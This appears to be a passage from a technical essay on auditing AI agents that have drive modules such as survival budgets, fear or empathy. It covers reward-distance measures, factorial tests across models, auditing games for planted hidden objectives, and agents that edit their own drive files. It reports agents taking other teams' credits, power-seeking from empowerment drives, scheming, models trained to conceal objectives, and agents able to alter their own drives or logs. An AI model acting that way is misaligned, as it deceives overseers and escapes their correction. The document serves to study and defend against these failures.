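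But all of these agents had needs of their own, so the experiment doesn't show that helping requires such needs, and a small calculation suggests that it doesn't. Suppose an agent tries to minimize the square of its own energy shortage plus c times the square of its partner's. The agent is 4 units short, the partner is 6 short, and one piece of food restores 3. Eating the food reduces the total by 15 (from 16 to 1 in the agent's term). Giving it away reduces the total by 27c (from 36c to 9c in the partner's term), so the agent shares if c is above 0.56. If the agent is 6 short and the partner is 4 short, it shares only if c is above 1.8. An agent with no needs would share in both cases for any positive c.

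In this example, the agent is kind because it is concerned for its partner, and its own vulnerability only gives it a reason to keep the food. Christov-Moore and colleagues could reply that the calculation assumes this concern, and that an agent needs to experience harm to recognize it in unfamiliar situations. That is a fair point about learning, and researchers could test it by comparing how agents trained with and without needs respond to new kinds of distress.

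Christov-Moore and other colleagues took the idea further in *The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care* (2025), proposing that an agent that can die should have drives to maintain itself and to increase its control over the future. They suggest empowerment for the second drive. They hope that care for others can develop from mortality and these drives. Judging by the earlier experiments with empowerment and survival budgets, power-seeking could develop too.

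### The case for leaving motivations out

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, thinks developers shouldn't build AI with motivations of its own. His essay *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (2025) warns about "seemingly conscious AI", which would convince people that it has an inner life whether or not it does. He lists intrinsic motivation among its ingredients, along with memory, a sense of self and claims of subjective experience. Developers could create the impression of desires with reward functions that the system is compelled to satisfy. Suleyman worries that people would become attached to such systems and campaign for their rights. In an interview with WIRED the following month, he said that an AI with its own desires and goals starts to seem like an independent being rather than something that serves humans.

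His objection applies to kind drives as well as selfish ones. A machine that worries about its users like a mother would probably seem more conscious than one that only follows instructions. Hinton would answer that an AI much smarter than people won't keep following instructions, so it needs to care about them. The two disagree partly about whether developers can control such a system without giving it any concern for people.

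Leaving out the drive module doesn't remove every motive to misbehave. In the office experiments, some agents without the module still took credits from other teams.

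## Auditing a drive module apart from its model

A developer who gives an agent fear or empathy to make it safer needs some way to check that the drive has that effect. An auditor can examine an explicit drive module separately from the language model, which is much harder to understand. Examining the module alone works well for checking its calculations, but less well for predicting what the agent will do, because that also depends on the model.

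### What ten lines of code let an auditor do

The energy meter, for example, loses a point with each model call and stops the agent at zero. An auditor can read its ten lines of code and might notice that nothing caps the balance at 100. They can try unusual inputs, such as a recharge on the last call. They can also freeze the reading, recompute past values from the log, or delete the meter.

An auditor can sometimes find a flaw in a drive module by reading its rules, without any test runs. For example, simple arithmetic shows that the scoring rule in *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* can select flattery despite a full-strength veto.

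*MicroVerse*, the simulation of agents competing for water, keeps the language model separate from the code that runs the world. Given the same list of actions and the same random seed, the world plays out identically every time. An auditor can therefore replay a log to check how a drive module responded to those actions, but not to find out whether the model would choose them again, because the model picks its words partly at random.

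### Where isolation breaks down

The meter only stores a number, and its effect depends on how the model responds. After reading "energy: 12 of 100", one model might make fewer calls and another might ask strangers for money. The ten lines of code are the same in both cases, so reading them won't reveal the difference. Modules that take effect regardless of the model's response, for instance by blocking an action, are easier to audit in isolation.

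Some drive modules are themselves neural networks. The critic in LeCun's design learns to predict future discomfort, and a curiosity bonus comes from a network's prediction errors. An auditor can learn about as little from reading these networks' weights as from reading a language model's. They can still test such a module on chosen inputs, or compare the reward it produces with one they understand.

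Finally, an agent that can edit its own files may change the module after the audit.

### Comparing two rewards

Comparing rewards number by number doesn't work, because very different numbers can lead to the same behaviour. Doubling every reward doesn't change which actions are best, and neither does adding a potential-based reward as described by Ng, Harada and Russell. Training an agent on the reward and watching how it behaves can also mislead. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. The agent looks well trained while it can reach A, but if A becomes unreachable it goes to C, the user's least favourite.

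Gleave and colleagues therefore compare the rewards directly, with a measure they call EPIC distance (for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first removes any potential-based part from each reward R:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in s′, and γ is the discount factor. S, A and S′ are random states and actions, and E averages over them. If a designer has added γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, the average of γR(s′, A, S′) contributes −γΦ(s′) and the average of −R(s, A, S′) contributes +Φ(s), which cancel the two added terms. The last term removes the constant that these averages leave.

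The second step takes a sample of transitions and calculates the correlation ρ between the two cleaned-up rewards:

EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

Rewards that differ only in scale or by potential-based shaping have a distance of 0. Unrelated rewards have a distance of about 0.71, and opposite rewards have a distance of 1. A correlation of 0.98 gives a distance of 0.1.

An auditor could check a drive by comparing the task reward alone with the task reward plus the drive's bonus. Suppose that, after the cleaning step, the bonus is uncorrelated with the task reward and has a fifth of its standard deviation. The correlation between the two rewards being compared is then 1/√(1 + 0.2²) = 0.98, so the distance is again 0.1. A potential-based bonus of any size would give a distance of 0. A curiosity bonus changes as the agent learns, so the auditor would have to freeze it and repeat the comparison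 at several points in training.

### How much a small distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits the harm of optimizing the wrong reward. An agent that behaves optimally for one reward loses at most

16 × K × ‖R‖ × distance / (1 − γ)

when the other reward, R, judges it. ‖R‖ is the typical size of that reward. K is at least 1, and it gets larger if the agents often make transitions that are rare in the auditor's sample.

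This guarantee is weaker than it looks. Suppose every reward is +1 or −1, γ is 0.9 and the distance is 0.1. Even if K is only 1, the formula allows a loss of 16, when the largest possible loss is 20 because totals range from −10 to 10. To guarantee a loss of at most 1, the distance would have to be about 0.006, which requires a correlation above 0.9999.

In practice, a small distance is often a better sign than this suggests, provided the sample covers the right situations. Gleave and colleagues tested several rewards in a simulated maze, including one called Mirage that they designed to get a misleadingly small distance. Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot behind a wall, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal.

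| | Reward learned from labels | Mirage |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from true reward, random moves | 0.036 | 0.017 |
| Distance, expert moves | 0.034 | 0.00005 |
| Distance, mixture of both | 0.026 | 0.397 |
| True score of an agent trained on it | −5.5 | −30.4 |

An agent trained on the true reward scored −5.2. When the comparison used random or expert moves, Mirage looked closer to the true reward than the harmless alternative did, because those moves rarely or never reached the spot behind the wall. Drive modules can easily have rarely visited states like this. A survival budget may do nothing unusual until the balance is almost zero, so a sample drawn from well-funded agents would miss the behavior that matters most.

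Learned drives are even harder to compare. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC's cleaning step evaluates a learned reward on transitions outside its training data, where the reward's values are inaccurate. The step pairs states at random, so a single transition might take a household robot from the kitchen to the roof. A fear network's score for that jump is meaningless, but it still affects the EPIC distance.

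### STARC

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proposes a family of distances with stronger guarantees. Like EPIC, STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) cleans up the rewards, brings them to the same scale and measures how far apart they are. Its cleaning step also removes differences that average out. For example, if an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, STARC treats a reward of 1 in both states the same as a reward of 2 in one and 0 in the other.

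The STARC distance is 0 exactly when two rewards rank all possible policies in the same order. Suppose reward 2 ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁. Then switching from π₁ to π₂ costs, in terms of reward 1, at most

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × distance

J₁ is a policy's expected total under reward 1, and U is a constant for the environment. STARC's guarantee limits the loss relative to the gap between the best and worst totals the agent could achieve. EPIC's guarantee depends instead on the size of the rewards, which can be huge even when the agent's choices hardly affect its total. STARC also has a converse guarantee that EPIC lacks. If the STARC distance is large, some switch of policy that doesn't lower the total under reward 2 causes a large loss under reward 1, relative to the same gap.

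Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random worlds. Their STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. Estimates were much less accurate in a simulated robot arm with continuous movement. On a scale from 0 to 2, the distance between a reward and a potential-shaped copy of it should have been 0, but the estimate was 0.90. An auditor who rejected any module with a distance above 0.1 would therefore have rejected a harmless one. The estimate for the opposite reward was 1.71, so the ranking was still correct.

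Published scales also need checking. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses a version that runs from 0 to 1 and puts unrelated rewards at about 0.5, but the formula it describes gives 0.71 for them.

Neither distance measures what an agent learns. In CoinRun, the agents learned the wrong goal even though the reward was correct and its distance from the intended reward was therefore 0. The distances also don't apply to a prompt line such as "energy: 12 of 100", because it isn't a reward.

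### Testing the module with several models

For a module that works through the prompt, the most direct test is to run the agent with and without it, and to repeat this with each model. Statisticians call this a factorial design. Here is an example with invented figures for the share of runs that include a harmful act:

| | Module off | Module on | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 1% | 2% | 1 point |
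| Model Q | 1% | 41% | 40 points |

The *interaction*, the difference between the two increases, is 39 points. An auditor who tested the module only with P would probably approve it without knowing how it affects Q. The average increase of 20.5 points is far from the increase in either model.

Small effects also take far more runs to detect than large ones. About 20 runs per cell would normally be enough to detect the change in Q. An auditor needs about 2,300 runs per cell to reliably tell 1% from 2%, so finding no significant difference in 100 runs of P would be weak evidence that the module is harmless.

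The test should include every model the scaffold might call, such as the cheaper one that Automaton switches to when its money runs low. Models could plausibly differ a lot, given how much crime varied between the towns in Emergence World.

*SchemeArena* (2026) studies scheming, where an agent secretly pursues goals its users don't share. It uses a factorial design that switches a goal and pressure on and off, and tests several models from different families. GPT-4o simulates the results of all the agents' tool calls, so differences between live services don't affect the comparison. An auditor could use the same design with a drive module in place of the goal.

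Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues changed one factor at a time in their office tasks. They tested a blocked official route and a critical task separately, so their results don't show what happens when the two occur together. A survival budget could create this combination. Their scoring method is worth copying because it mainly checks the final state of the system, such as whether credits moved between accounts, and doesn't rely on the agent's explanation.

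Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also describe a study by Hopman and colleagues in which agents rarely schemed in realistic scenarios but were very sensitive to prompt snippets that encouraged agency. A drive module may add such a snippet without its developer intending it. The test should therefore also include a condition in which the module's wording stays in the prompt but the drive's reading never changes. Nothing else should change at the same time. OpenLife's researchers, by contrast, removed a safety clause and altered several other parts of the scaffold together.

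### Searching the model for a hidden objective

If a drive was part of training, switching off its module does not remove what the model learned from it, so an auditor has to search the model itself. Researchers practise this in auditing games, where one group plants a behaviour in a model and another tries to find it. In a 2025 game by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams found the model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in reward models.

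In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger set of 56 models. They chose 14 behaviours and trained each into four models using different methods, then trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another model to write many openings for the audited model to continue as plain text, without the usual chat format.

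One of the planted behaviours, a hidden aim of making users attached to the model, resembles an affiliation drive. The investigator reliably found it in ordinary conversation because the model showed it often. The investigator had much more trouble finding behaviours that appear only in particular situations, so it might also miss a drive that becomes active only when a need is unmet.

Success rates varied widely with the training method. Across all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs with the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and in 22.2% of runs with models that had learned from demonstrations and had stronger training against confessing. Curiosity bonuses and other training rewards reinforce what a model does, which seems closer to training on demonstrations than on documents, so the lower figure may be the better guide.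 Success is also easier in the game than in a real audit, where nobody can tell the auditor which of ten guesses is correct.

Tools that look inside the model had mixed results. One that breaks the model's activity into separate features raised detection of a bias against AI regulation from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. Another that pushed the model toward honesty lowered overall success to 22.3%, partly because its outputs then included confessions to faults it didn't have.

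Asking a model about its goals has the same problem. In *Did you lie?* (2026), a Llama 3.3 model with no planted objective falsely confessed on 4 of 22 questions, including a claim that it had a hidden objective.

Newer methods look promising in narrower tests. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) planted three odd objectives in each of two models, including promoting a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse. The method found internal features that directly named the objectives. However, it ranked features by comparing transcripts with and without the objective, so the auditor had to know beforehand which transcripts showed it. For a drive module, an auditor could get the two sets by collecting transcripts with the module on and off.

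*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports success on all seven AuditBench models tested. The researchers had first screened 13 models and dropped six that did not show their supposed behaviour clearly enough. This made the test cleaner, but a real auditor would also have to examine models whose behaviour is faint.

Researchers planted all of these behaviours. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether tools that help find planted behaviours also help find those that arise naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted behaviours may be easier to find, because narrow training changes only a small part of the model. A search that finds nothing is therefore only weak evidence that a drive has left no trace in the model.

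### Checking the declared mood against the emotion vectors

When a module stores a mood, an auditor with access to the model's internal activity can compare that mood with the emotion vectors. If the log records "calm" on every turn while activation of the "desperate" vector keeps rising, the log is probably a poor guide to what the agent will do.

The auditor has to measure the vectors in the right place. Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion readings during Claude's reply correlated at 0.87 with readings just before it, and at 0.59 with readings at the end of the user's message. When the user's emotion differed from that of a suitable response, readings at those two earlier points were almost unrelated (0.11). Sharma's controller stores the valence of the user's message, so comparing that value with readings just before the reply could suggest a fault where none exists.

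Agreement between the module's mood and the model's emotion vectors can be misleading. If the scaffold puts "mood: desperate" in the prompt, the "desperate" vector may respond simply because the model has read the word. Hiding that line from the model for some turns, while the module keeps calculating the mood, would make the check more informative. The two can also disagree for innocent reasons, because the vectors follow whatever emotion matters for the text at hand. A calm agent might fail the check while drafting an angry complaint for a customer.

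An auditor could instead ask the model for its mood, which is also possible with closed models. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, tested such self-reports in eight open models of 1 to 27 billion weights. They trained probes, which are directions much like emotion vectors, for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. At each turn of 800 conversations, they compared the probe readings with the model's ratings of itself from 0 to 9.

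Over ten turns, the probe readings for wellbeing, interest and focus fell while the ratings rose. Asking for a rating also changed the probe readings, typically by about three standard deviations, and so did a neutral question about the length of the last reply. The ratings matched readings taken after the question better than those taken before it, but a rating was most closely related to its own concept's probe in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and concept. Larger models did no better.

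The ratings carried some information, since steering a model along a probe usually moved its rating in the expected direction. But a module that updates its mood by asking the model for a rating may be storing a state that the question helped create, so the auditor should read the vectors without asking the model anything.

Even a perfect match between an agent's log and its vectors wouldn't show that the agent is safe. An agent would pass a consistency check if its log and vectors both indicated desperation, or if both indicated calm while it cheated.

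### When the agent edits its own drives

OpenLife's researchers started from the OpenClaw scaffold. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) explains that an agent running on OpenClaw updates its own identity and behaviour files. If a drive is written in one of those files, an audit describes only the version that existed at the time.

Restoring the old file may not undo the change. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, gave an agent a self-description that emphasized careful reasoning, then replaced it with one that emphasized quick, decisive answers. The agent next dealt with users who preferred speed and confidence, and could store memories of them. Finally, Tallam restored the original description but left the memories in place. A judge model rated how strongly the answers showed the decisive style:

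| Self-description | Memories | Decisive style |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 2.0 |
| Edited | None | 7.0 |
| Edited | Kept | 7.0 |
| Original restored | Kept | 5.4 |

Of the 5-point increase, 3.4 points (68%) remained after the restoration. The test was small, with five tasks and one family of models, and it had no control agent that kept the original description throughout but met the same users. Those users' preferences might have made such an agent more decisive too, so the result doesn't show that the edit caused the lasting change. Either way, an auditor who restores a drive file should restore the memories as well.

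The MicroVerse simulation tracks edits by giving each agent an original "soul file" that it can't change and a copy that it can. It records the copy at fixed intervals as well as after each edit, so the record includes moments the agent didn't choose. In nine runs, agents added 111 moral boundaries to their copies, 27 of them about self-deception, such as "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy."

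An edit to the text doesn't prove a change in behaviour, as the paper warns. One agent, Hale, revised its identity five times without completing a trade. An auditor would therefore need to rerun behavioural tests after important edits. The log should also be stored where the agent can't write to it, because otherwise the agent could change the log along with the drive.

### A procedure for an audit

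An audit of an agent with a drive module could go as follows:

1. Save the exact version of the model, the scaffold, the module, the drive files and the memories. MicroVerse has tried this for identity files.
2. Read the module's formulas and work through extreme cases, such as an empty balance or several unmet needs at once. This works on paper for Mikeda and Goertzel's design, but they haven't published a complete system to check it against.
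3. If the module produces a reward, compare the task reward with and without it using STARC or EPIC, and include rare states in the sample. Researchers have tried both measures in small worlds and simulated robots. Using them to approve a drive is a proposal.
4. Run the agent with the module on, off and stuck at a constant reading, with every model the scaffold can call. Sharma has compared a mood controller with no controller across several models, and SchemeArena has crossed goals with pressure. The full three-way test is a proposal.
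5. If the drive was part of training, search the model for what it learned. Researchers have tried this on planted behaviours, with mixed success. Using transcripts with the module on and off to guide the search is a proposal.
6. If the module stores a mood, compare it with the emotion vectors just before each reply, without asking the model how it feels. Researchers have tested the vectors, but the comparison with a module's log is a proposal.
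7. After deployment, record every edit to the drive files and repeat the test in step 4 when the files or the model change. MicroVerse has tried the recording. Repeating the test after each important edit is a proposal.
8. Practise undoing a bad edit, and check the agent's behaviour afterwards. Tallam has tried this on a small scale by restoring the self-description. Restoring the memories too is a proposal.

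An auditor with little time should start by reading the module's formulas, which takes almost no effort, and then run the agent with and without the module. A module that passes with one model needs to be retested when the developer switches models.
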